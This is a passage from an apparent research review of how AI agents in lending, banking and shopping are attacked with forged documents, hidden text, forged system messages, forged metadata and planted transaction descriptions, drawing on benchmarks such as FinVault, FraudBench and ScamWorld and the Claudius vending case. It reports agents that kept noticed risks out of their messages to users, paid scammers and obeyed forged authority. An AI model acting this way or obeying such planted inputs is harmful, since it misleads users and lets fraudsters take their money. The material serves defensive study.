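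*CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces such attacks to the gap between the page a person sees and the text software extracts. White text is the simplest way to exploit this gap. The benchmark's review of earlier work also covers manipulated fonts, which show one character on the page but produce another when the text is extracted. A payslip with such a font could show a human reviewer a modest salary and give the agent a higher one, and it would contain no instruction for a filter to detect.

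Software can detect hidden text by comparing the text extracted from a file with what is visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, and reports a very low false-alarm rate and good results on real documents. A lender can also give the agent only an image of each page, which removes any instructions hidden in invisible text. Neither method detects an altered salary printed in ordinary visible type.

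*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) documents text that job applicants hid in real résumé PDFs, mostly by making it white or low-contrast. The hidden passages include lists of skills, a description of a senior engineering job and a professional certificate. Because these are claims rather than commands, a filter that looks for commands to the model would probably miss them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of loan files, where applicants could use the same trick to add income or savings.

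### FinVault's 963 cases

The broadest test of agents that can approve loans is *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It simulates 31 workplaces, including a personal loan desk, a mortgage lender, an insurance claims office and a bank department that reviews international transfers. Each gives the agent tools to read and change a database. *FinVault* defines 107 vulnerabilities, each a specific way to break a rule, based on patterns from real regulatory cases. Thirty of them are fraudulent approvals. The test applies eight attack techniques to each vulnerability, for 856 attacks, and adds 107 legitimate requests, for a total of 963 cases.

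Many safety tests read only the agent's reply, so a promise to approve a loan may count the same as an approval. FinVault also checks what happened in the database. For a vulnerability $v$, the test is

$$f_v(s,a,h)=\bigvee_{c\in\mathcal{C}_v}\Big(f_t(a,c)\wedge f_s(s,c)\wedge f_c(h,c)\Big)$$

where $a$ is the agent's tool call, $s$ is the state of the database, $h$ is the conversation so far, and $\mathcal{C}_v$ is a set of conditions that the agent must not breach. An attack succeeds if, for at least one condition $c$, the tool call, the database and the conversation all show the breach.

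Yang and colleagues tested ten models, most of them from 2025. The table's last column gives the share of the 107 vulnerabilities that at least one of the eight techniques exploited.

| Model | ASR, all scenarios | ASR, "Credit and Lending" | Vulnerabilities exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.3% | 86% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 28.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 26.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 23.9% | 77% |
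| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 12.0% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 15.2% | 55% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 12.5% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 9.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 26% |

The number of vulnerabilities, in the last column, matters more for a lender whose applicants can try again. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest attack success rate, but its failures are spread over 28 vulnerabilities, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed slightly more often. An attacker who tried every technique would therefore find more ways to exploit Haiku 4.5.

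The techniques are conversational and include posing as a manager or auditor, giving the agent a new role, claiming that the system is in test mode, and pleading an emergency. Telling the agent to play a role and forging system messages each worked 64.5% of the time on Qwen3-Max, but forged messages worked only 3.7% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to a firmer separation between the owner's instructions and the user's text, and to a tendency to ask for clarification before acting.

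An agent that rarely approves anything would score well against attacks, as the models that hardly traded did on altered cryptocurrency prices, but it could also hold up honest customers. Yang and colleagues used 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms by separate guard models. Their results do not show how many of those requests each agent completed.

### What the credit column contains

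Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates in credit to its clear numerical rules, and the high rates in insurance, up to 65.2%, to its many exceptions and urgent claims. Their list of scenarios does not support this explanation. Of the 184 attacks in the "Credit and Lending" group, only 56 concern personal loans or the financing of commodity trades. The others concern insurance claims, investment advice, money laundering, employee share schemes and merchant approval. The insurance group contains no insurance scenarios, though it does include the credit review for supply-chain finance.

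The mislabelling seems to affect the results as well as the list. The 41.3% rate is 76 out of 184 cases, and the other nine rates in the column also match whole numbers of cases out of 184. Mortgage lending is in the risk management group, and checks on how borrowers use their loans are in the payments group. The range from 41.3% to 2.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how easily someone can persuade these models to make a bad loan, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

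### Approval after a failed check

Three of FinVault's vulnerabilities come closest to forged records. In the false-document case, a verification tool returns a warning or doesn't respond, and the attack succeeds if the agent approves the application anyway. In double financing, a borrower uses the same asset, such as an unpaid invoice, to get money from several lenders. The registry shows that somebody has already pledged the invoice, and the attack again succeeds if the agent approves. The fake-confirmation case is the clearest example of forged metadata. A forged message claims that a mandatory check is complete, and the agent skips it.

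In the first two of these cases, the lender's tools have already found the problem or failed to rule it out, so FinVault measures whether the agent obeys the warning, not whether it can recognise a forgery. If the verification tool passed a well-made false payslip, or the registry had no entry for the earlier pledge, the agent would approve the loan without breaking any rule, and FinVault would record no successful attack.

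Another example, a loan request that the agent refused, shows how much depends on the figures. Somebody posing as a colleague asked the agent to finish approving 1.5 million yuan for a customer who earned 15,000 a month. The agent refused because the lender's rules cap a loan at 15 times monthly income and never allow more than 500,000. For a monthly income $y$, the limit is

$$L=\min(15y,\;500{,}000)$$

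This customer could borrow 225,000 yuan. With a forged payslip for 33,400 a month, the limit would rise to 500,000, and the agent would enforce that limit too. The fixed cap would still apply because it doesn't depend on anything the applicant supplies.

Yang and colleagues define every attack as a user request, so the evidence on forged files is indirect, even where an attack's label suggests otherwise. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety layer that its developers tested on FinVault, lists document fabrication and manipulation of pledges among four families of attack. Fake-news research has run equivalent comparisons thousands of times, but no study described here gives an agent the same loan file with a genuine payslip and with an altered one, then counts the approvals that change.

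### Guard models and their false alarms

Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, which read the conversation and flag attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 sort text into general safety categories such as non-violent crime and privacy. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the researchers wrote a policy with six financial categories, including fraud and attempts to bypass controls.

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
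|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so a flag from it is slight evidence that a request is legitimate. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the most relevant policy but missed nearly four in five attacks.

Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three guard models. At a lender where one request in 100 is an attack, it would flag about six of the ten attacks in every 1,000 requests, along with 296 of the 990 legitimate ones. Only about one alarm in 50 would be correct, and staff clearing the other 49 might soon stop reading alarms carefully. None of the guard models compares a payslip with a bank's records, so a forged one in an otherwise polite conversation gives them little to detect.

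### False inputs to a numerical score

Many lenders use a statistical model, not a language model, to score borrowers from fields such as income and debt. An agent may only collect the fields and act on the score. A forged payslip then enters the model as a false income figure. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested such manipulation in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, using nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with individual investors. They trained three kinds of model to distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted.

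The attacks could change only fields that an applicant might plausibly influence, namely income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance and usage of revolving credit such as cards, the purpose of the loan, and the zip code. One standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves each permitted field by a fixed amount in whichever direction makes the applicant look safer:

$$x' = x-\varepsilon\, m\odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,\text{repaid})\big)$$

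Here $x$ is the applicant's data, scaled so that every field runs from 0 to 1, and $m$ blocks changes to forbidden fields. The attack moves against the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which makes "repaid" a more likely prediction. The step size $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Another attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. A third sets some values to their extremes at random to simulate crude falsification or bad data.

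The defence is adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the model's training data. The table shows the share of actual defaulters that the transformer, the most complex of the three models, correctly flagged.

| Training data | Honest files | Fixed-step attack | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With fixed-step examples | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
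| With DeepFool examples | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| With a mix of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

Without the defence, DeepFool cut the number of defaulters the model caught from about 9,350 to 6,230, out of roughly 12,300 in each test set. The neural network the researchers tested dropped much less under the same attack, from 77.3% to 75.1%.

The figures above 90% overstate how well the models would work on real applicants. After training on fixed-step examples, the transformer separated defaulters from other borrowers more accurately when the defaulters were lying than when everyone was honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model partly learns to recognise the fixed shift. The models also classified the same share of good borrowers correctly with and without the targeted attacks, which suggests that the researchers altered only the data of people who later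 defaulted. That would make a lie a sure sign of default in the test. Real applicants who would repay also round up their incomes, so a lie would be a much less reliable sign in practice.

Training the transformer on fixed-step examples as a defence also made it miss more defaulters. On honest files, the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, even though its overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. Most borrowers repay, so a model can gain accuracy by flagging fewer people. Mixed training avoided most of the drop in defaulters caught and is the better choice when a lender doesn't know which attack to expect.

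These attacks may not closely resemble real fraud. The gradient attacks and DeepFool require access to the model's calculations, which an applicant would not normally have. A step of 0.1 changes a field by a tenth of its whole range, which for income could be a much bigger lie than a forger would risk. Lenders usually get card balances from the credit bureau, so an applicant can't change them by typing a different number. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are stylised, and they recommend plausibility rules and outside verification alongside adversarial training.

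### Evidence that leads back to its source

Lessard and four other executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and record-keeping systems, wrote a white paper on merchant underwriting, the review a payment company carries out before it lets a business accept cards. They start from verification and define "distance from the truth" as the gap between a decision and the evidence needed to justify it.

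Lessard and colleagues give the example of a payment company checking a merchant's name and tax number. The company could accept an uploaded tax form as proof, or it could ask the US tax authority whether the two match. Only the tax authority holds the records needed to confirm this. Even then, a match doesn't establish who owns the business or whether the applicant may act for it, so Lessard and colleagues want a separate result for each question instead of a single "verified" flag.

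They also want a record of where each item originally came from. Two data vendors that copied the same filing would repeat any error in it, and a reviewer who counted them as independent would be too confident in the data. The same problem arises when the payslip, bank statement and employer's letter in a loan file all came from the applicant's laptop.

Each record would also include several dates, such as when the fact was true and when the lender retrieved it, and the system would repeat critical checks just before acting. For a loan against an invoice, the system would check the registry again before releasing the money, since the borrower may have pledged the invoice elsewhere after the first check.

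Lessard and colleagues offer no evidence that this prevents losses. They propose a 90-day trial in which the system would run beside a payment company's existing merchant review, while independent reviewers judged the cases where the two disagreed. They acknowledge that the trial could not show what a refused merchant would have cost. They also warn that missing evidence is not proof of fraud. This matters for borrowers with informal jobs or short credit histories, because there may be no database that can confirm their income.

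Lenders would prefer to get bank statements directly from the bank, but they can't always do so. A US rule would have required banks to share such data at the customer's request. A court suspended the rule's compliance dates on 29 October 2025, so lenders depend on whatever connections the banks allow.

### Duties to borrowers and regulators

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The government's sample form includes "Unable to verify income" as a reason. If an agent reports only that a payslip looks suspicious, the lender does not have a reason of this kind, so it needs a record of which check failed.

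The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. A lender that refuses a loan because of a bureau report must tell the applicant which bureau supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute errors. These duties do not cover payslips that applicants upload. For mortgages, federal rules require lenders to verify income with reasonably reliable third-party records. Payslips can qualify because employers issue them, so a lender that relies on a convincing forgery may appear to have complied.

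The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, its guidance on managing model risk, with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. Yang and colleagues cite SR 11-7 as classifying financial AI as high-risk, but it contains no such category. Guidance from 2023 holds banks responsible for work they outsource, which would include a vendor's loan agent. Regulators proposed a replacement on 15 September 2026, but Lessard and colleagues report that the 2023 guidance remains in effect in the meantime and that the proposal keeps banks responsible for outsourced work.

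The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers and users of these systems will have duties on risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as a program that only looks for forged payslips, but an agent that decides on the loan is still high-risk. Reviews of companies' creditworthiness also fall outside this category.

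Lenders do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses including credit scoring and to August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already lets applicants contest a loan refusal made by software alone and ask for a person to review it. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An honest applicant whom an agent refuses because it wrongly suspects forgery can therefore insist that a person review the file.

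## False callers, false confirmations and fraudulent payees

Unlike loan applicants, who have to forge documents, a caller may be able to rob a bank customer just by lying. The caller gives the bank's customer-service agent a real customer's stolen details and asks for an ordinary transfer. When an agent shops or pays bills for a user, the liar is instead the seller. Neither liar has to plant instructions for the agent, and the same is true of someone who forges an invoice. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that work across many requests, notes that an attacker may only need to supply the account number that receives the money.

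### 107 fraudulent calls to a simulated bank

For *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) built a fictional bank with 125 customers, 126 accounts and 698 internal policy documents. The bank's agent has 17 tools, which it can use to check a caller's identity, change contact details, reset a PIN, unfreeze a card or move money. It can also give the caller access to additional tools. Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller from a script that sets the goal, the facts the caller knows and the kinds of pressure to apply. The caller cannot look into the bank's database and learns a protected detail only if the agent reveals it. Pai and Xian avoided heavily safety-trained models as callers because those often refuse to play a fraudster, which would make the bank's agent look safer than it is.

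The public test contains 107 tasks, with nine for each of ten kinds of fraud and 17 longer attacks that chain several steps. Some tasks involve a request that fails only one check, such as one for a cash-machine limit $10 above the cap. The researchers wrote all the tasks by hand and removed giveaways such as an account name containing the word "mule".

Each task has its own list of requirements $R$, about three on average. A judge model reads the whole conversation $\tau$, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement:

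$$J(\tau,R)=\bigwedge_{r\in R} r(\tau)$$

Tests typically require the agent to reveal no protected data, recognise the sign of fraud, and give the correct reason when it passes the call to a person. An agent that refuses a fraudulent transfer for the wrong reason therefore fails even though the customer loses nothing, so the failure rate is not the share of calls in which a thief would have got the money.

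Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 64.5% of the tasks, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. The table shows the four agents' combined results for each kind of fraud.

| Kind of fraud | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Card fraud | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Theft of customer data | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Injected instructions | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| False authority, urgency or sympathy | 27 of 36 (75%) |
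| Invented or blended identity | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Account takeover | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Use of stolen personal details | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| False disputes and refund claims by the customer | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Payments a customer was tricked into making | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Chained attacks | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Money mules | 5 of 36 (14%) |

A money mule moves stolen money through their own account to hide where it came from. Mules, tricked customers and customers who make false claims are usually the real account holders, so they pass the identity check honestly and it gives the agent no reason to stop. The agents did much better where a fraudster had to get past an explicit lock, such as a frozen card.

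Each agent ran the 107 tasks only once, so its score has a margin of about nine points either way, and the results do not establish how the four agents rank. The judge, which is also GPT-5.4 Nano, read only the transcript. Pai and Xian plan to add a program that inspects the tool calls, and they warn that without one the judge can pass an agent that sounded careful but moved the money. The reported runs also contain no honest customers, so it is unknown how many the best-scoring agent would have turned away. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, an agent-software company. Google Cloud supplied computing for the tests, and two of the four agents were Google's.

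In these runs, the agent's search tool returned the policy documents the task needed. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules among all 698 documents by itself, its score fell to 51.0%. Pai and Xian plausibly attribute the fall to poor searching, but only 21 of the 107 tasks have a list of the documents they need, so it is unclear what the search returned for the rest.

### A transfer that depends on an earlier sentence

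One of Pai and Xian's examples is a transfer between two accounts of the same owner, which becomes unsafe once the caller has admitted that the money is somebody else's payroll. In an invented version of such a call, a woman passes the identity check and asks the agent to send $4,000 to a stranger. When the agent asks why, she says that a company paid its staff's wages into her account and she is passing them on for a small commission. The agent refuses, because this is typical of a money mule. She asks it to move the $4,000 to her own savings account instead.

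| Check on the second request (illustrative) | Same request, no earlier admission | After the admission |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | Yes | Yes |
| Both accounts have the same owner | Yes | Yes |
| Amount within her limit | Yes | Yes |
| Whose money it is | Presumably hers | Other people's, by her own account |
| Right response | Make the transfer | Hold the money and pass the case to a person |

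The bank's records are identical in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the request and the records would approve the transfer in both. The cases differ only in something the caller said earlier. Moving the money to savings is a way to get it one step further from its source.

Even a careful agent can lose this evidence. If the woman hangs up and calls again, the new conversation starts without her admission unless the agent saved it to her file. The agent should treat such remarks with some caution because they are unverified. A bookkeeper for a family business might honestly say that the money is for wages, so there is good reason to involve a person before anyone freezes an account.

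FraudBench's chained attacks rely on this kind of history, and the agents passed 37% of them, compared with 60% of the other tasks. Pai and Xian say this supports their view that an agent's hardest job is to keep track of what a caller has already given away. They have not yet tested this by comparing an agent that receives the full conversation with one that receives only the latest message. Some of the chained attacks also end in an ordinary-looking transfer, and the agents handled suspicious transfers badly even in shorter calls.

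### 363 rebuilt scam websites

Agents that act for a buyer have to judge the other party without bank records. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this on copies of real scam websites. It uses copies because scam sites disappear quickly and an agent that paid on a live one would give money to criminals. Starting from 88,009 reported addresses, the researchers rebuilt 363 scam sites on their own computers, including fake shops, investment platforms, rental listings and prize draws in 26 languages. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites.

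A shop that takes payment and never delivers may look normal until the parcel fails to arrive. To give the agent a fair chance, every scam site shows at least one sign of fraud before the decisive step, such as a deposit that the small print says will not count towards the rent. About half the original pages already contained this sign, at least in part, and the researchers added it to the others, so real scams will often be harder to spot.

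The agent starts on the site with a request from its user, such as booking a flat, and can click, type, scroll and open pages. The site's log records whether the agent makes the payment or hands over the data. If it does either, the attempt counts as deceived, whatever the agent tells the user afterwards. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the user asked the agent directly whether the site was a scam.

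| Model | Deceived | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams recognised when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% |

Luna's lead is weaker than it looks, because it warned the user about a suspicious site in 79% of attempts, the same rate as Haiku. The difference is that Luna neither paid nor warned in 10% of attempts, mostly because it got stuck, which kept it from losing money.

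Altogether, the sites deceived the agents in 492 of 2,262 attempts. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled no model and 13 fooled all six. The hardest fifth accounted for two-thirds of the deceptions. These sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

The agents rarely looked for more information before paying. They visited the site's terms, reviews, contact or "about" page in only 13 of the 492 attempts in which they were deceived. When the researchers let Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

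### Concern noted, payment made

The agents went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a crypto wallet. Even after raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment attempts (23%), compared with 3 of 360 attempts (under 1%) that involved credentials, card details or wallets.

The user would often not have known that the agent had a concern. Wu, Liu and colleagues found 220 deceived attempts in which the agent had named a risk specific to the site. In 164 of these, the risk appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages. Part of this analysis depends on automated labels, and the paper's totals for deceived agents that raised a concern range from 220 to 354, apparently because the definitions differ. The size of the gap between money and secrets is better established than either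 rate.

Of 354 deceived agents that expressed concern, 317 cited the user's request as the reason to continue. One agent paid a fee of 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any charge below it, although a user who allows $200 for a flat has not agreed to send that money to a private individual. Most of the agents that stopped treated the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

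The user's request can't be the full explanation. In some tasks the user's instructions contained a password, a code or a wallet's recovery phrase, and the agents never submitted it. If a request were enough to override their doubts, they should have submitted these too. The models seem to follow a firmer rule about secrets than about money, perhaps because their developers trained them to protect credentials. ScamWorld did not test where the rule comes from.

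Requests for payment also look less suspicious than requests for secrets. Anyone who asks an agent to buy something expects it to pay, so an extra fee looks like part of the purchase, and many honest businesses charge deposits. Hardly any honest website asks for a recovery phrase, which gives full control of a wallet. The agents were more likely to continue after noticing an extra fee or a private payee than after noticing a suspicious web address. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between payments and secrets persisted after they adjusted for the model, the language and the position of the warning sign, but they do not claim to have shown its cause.

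Two checks suggest that the results do not depend much on whether the agents took the payments seriously. Gemini speculated in 70% of its attempts that somebody was testing it, but leaving out every attempt with such remarks changed no model's rate by more than eight percentage points. Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible also made almost no difference, turning 77 deceptions into warnings and 61 warnings into deceptions.

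Adding a different sentence to the user's request worked far better. This note said that some websites may be scams and told the agent to "check before you pay or share details". On payment tasks, the three models' deception rate fell from 34% to 2%. In 132 of the cases where an agent was deceived without the note, it had already named a risk. With the note, it stopped and warned the user in 130 of those cases. The models with the note failed only 5 of 159 legitimate tasks that they had completed without it.

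So the agents could recognise most of these scams, as their answers to the direct question also showed, but they did not act on what they noticed when given an ordinary request. In the *Beyond Belief* tests, by contrast, a model's credibility rating had little bearing on whether it acted. ScamWorld's note may have worked better because it tied the check to the payment. The note was tested only on sites that display a sign of fraud, and would help less against a shop that shows none. Wu, Liu and colleagues had no human baseline, so the results do not show whether a person would have done better.

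### Invented awards and the first offer

A dishonest seller can also try to make its agent's offer look better than its competitors'. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, places agents for customers in a market with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them and pays for the offer it accepts. In some runs, one business's description was manipulated to include invented awards and certificates, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions.

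Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although a strongly worded injected instruction affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business that used injected instructions. Fake credentials and invented reviews also led the two open models to pay the dishonest business more.

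These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the sellers and customers are synthetic. Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received, a weakness that a seller can exploit without making a false claim. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many conditions the models hardly ever chose the third. A fraudulent seller whose software replies within a second could benefit more from its speed than from an invented award, because an agent that accepts the first offer has nothing to compare it with.

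### A forged sender inside a genuine message

A seller that invents an award is making a false statement in a field it can fill in as it likes. Outsiders are not supposed to control other fields. When an agent reads an email through a tool, the sender writes the text, but the mail service supplies the sender's address. A payment agent might be told to accept new account details only from the finance director, and it would rely on that address to enforce the rule.

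Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed how text in an open field, such as an email's body, can pass for data in a protected one, such as the sender's name. An ordinary program separates the fields by exact punctuation marks, but a language model receives the whole tool output as one stretch of text and has to infer where each field ends. If an email's body contains something that resembles the start of a second email, the model may treat that text as a separate message from, say, the finance director. The imitation does not have to be exact. Replacing the special characters with harmless equivalents, which protects ordinary programs, did not stop the attack.

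The researchers express the effect as a near-equality. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the data that outsiders can write, and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\Vert$ meaning that one text is embedded in another:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\Vert D_A)\big)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,\;D_U)\big)$$

On the left, the attacker has written only where outsiders may write, yet the model's output is nearly the same as on the right, where the text sits among the trusted data. An injected instruction would make the model treat $D_A$ as part of $I$. In this pure case of forged metadata, the model still follows its owner's instructions but applies them to a forged record.

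Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on products already in use. A planted product review led three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, to press "Buy Now" when they were trying to open more reviews. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker cannot predict. Three coding agents approved code without inspecting it because a forged record of their earlier work indicated that they had already done so. A similar forged record could lead a payment agent to skip a required check of a supplier's account before paying.

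A person who must approve each action may not notice the forgery. Claude in Chrome asked for permission, but its message did not identify the button it was about to press. The coding agents displayed their reasoning, which was based on the forged record and made approval look safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

To measure how often such forgeries work, the researchers used AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking and travel tools. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2, 108 attacks with forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, while 935 attacks with injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time. The researchers then added several defences.

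| Defence | Forged data succeeds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on what each tool call may contain | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where every value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter that screens inputs for attacks caught 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 forgeries, because a forged record contains no instruction to detect. Random labels failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list. When asked to add up a customer's payments, the agent included a fake transaction despite its wrong label.

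The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% is partly because the forgeries were new, whereas the injected instructions came from a well-known public set and developers train their models to resist such text. The success rate also includes wrong answers, not just wrong actions, and the attacker had to know the format of the tool's output. Still, GPT-5.2 was not unusually weak. In a simpler test that only asked models to read values from a tool's output, six models from three companies accepted forged values 31% to 43% of the time in a common data format and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages.

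### Planted text in a two-cent transfer

An outsider can get text to a bank's agent through the bank's own records. Blue41, a security company, tested a European bank's assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The testers sent €0.02 (the company's page also says €0.01) to a customer account, with planted text in the transfer description. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and displayed a false request to log in again. In an earlier version of the write-up, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) identify the bank as Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

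The planted text was an injected instruction, but the victim was the customer. A stranger's message reached them inside the bank's app, in the bank's name, and it could mention their real transactions. Anyone who had learned to distrust links in emails would have had little reason to distrust this one. An assistant that could make payments would have given the attacker a more direct route to the money.

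The bank already had filters, which according to Blue41 recognised a crude version of the attack but missed one that looked like ordinary transaction data. The test took place under controlled conditions, and Blue41 and the bank confirmed afterwards that their fixes worked. They had discussed options including limits on the transaction text the assistant reads and the links it can show, but Blue41 does not specify which of them the bank adopted. Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants. It gives no success rate for the attack, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

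Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes another team's attempt to use the same field. SEPA, the European system for euro payments, limits transfer descriptions to 140 characters. This leaves little space for elaborate text, though Blue41's text evidently fitted.

### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists try to trick Claudius, an AI agent that ran a snack machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three-week trial, in which the agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with nearly 70 journalists over Slack.

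The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One journalist falsely told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. Its losses passed $1,000.

Anthropic then installed a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while Claudius refused discounts. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed it a forged PDF that described the business as a Delaware company with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She also forged board minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed these claims on to Seymour, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything became free again.

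The papers were false about who had the authority to give orders, not about a price or an invoice, and Seymour heard of the board's decision from Claudius, the agent it was meant to supervise. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as both ran on the same model. In an earlier test at Anthropic's own offices, Seymour had approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Claudius had also accepted, without evidence, a claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a name for the chief executive. It then announced that an employee had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

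Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its rules as its conversation history grew. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, and suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too obliging in business. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The case also differs from organised fraud, because the people dealing with Claudius were newsroom staff playing for free snacks.

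Procedures helped more than supervision did. In its own offices, Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the quotes became more realistic. Claudius also could not pay for purchases itself, so a person had to approve each one. A similar rule could have required checking company papers against Delaware's public register, which would show whether the company existed. However, the free search does not list directors, so it could not have confirmed that Long's board was real even if the company was genuine.

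## Checking whether an input is genuine and true

Delaware's register could have shown whether the company in Katherine Long's forged papers existed, but not whether its board had met. Most checks have a similar limit, because proving where a statement came from does not prove that it is true.

| Check | What it can establish | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or authenticated feed | Who issued the data, and that nobody has altered it since | The content, or the identity of the person using the issuer's account |
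| Record from the source of record | What the bank, employer or exchange has on file | An entry that rests on an earlier lie |
| Corroboration | That several sources make the same claim | All of them, if they copied one another |
| Comparison with known state | That the claim fits what the agent already has on record | Any lie that fits |
| Screening by a model | That the text looks like known fakes, or doesn't | A fake written like a real report |

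### Signatures and authenticated feeds

A publisher computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone can test the signature with the publisher's public key, and the test fails if somebody has changed a single character of the message or signed it with another key. An authenticated feed gives similar assurance for a whole connection, so an operator can be confident the prices come from the vendor's server. Either would stop a forger who alters a headline between the publisher and the agent.

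Authentication does not help if the publisher's own text is false. Wang and Saxena write that "a signature binds origin, not truth". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several US universities, similarly recommends that authentication should never confer trust automatically.

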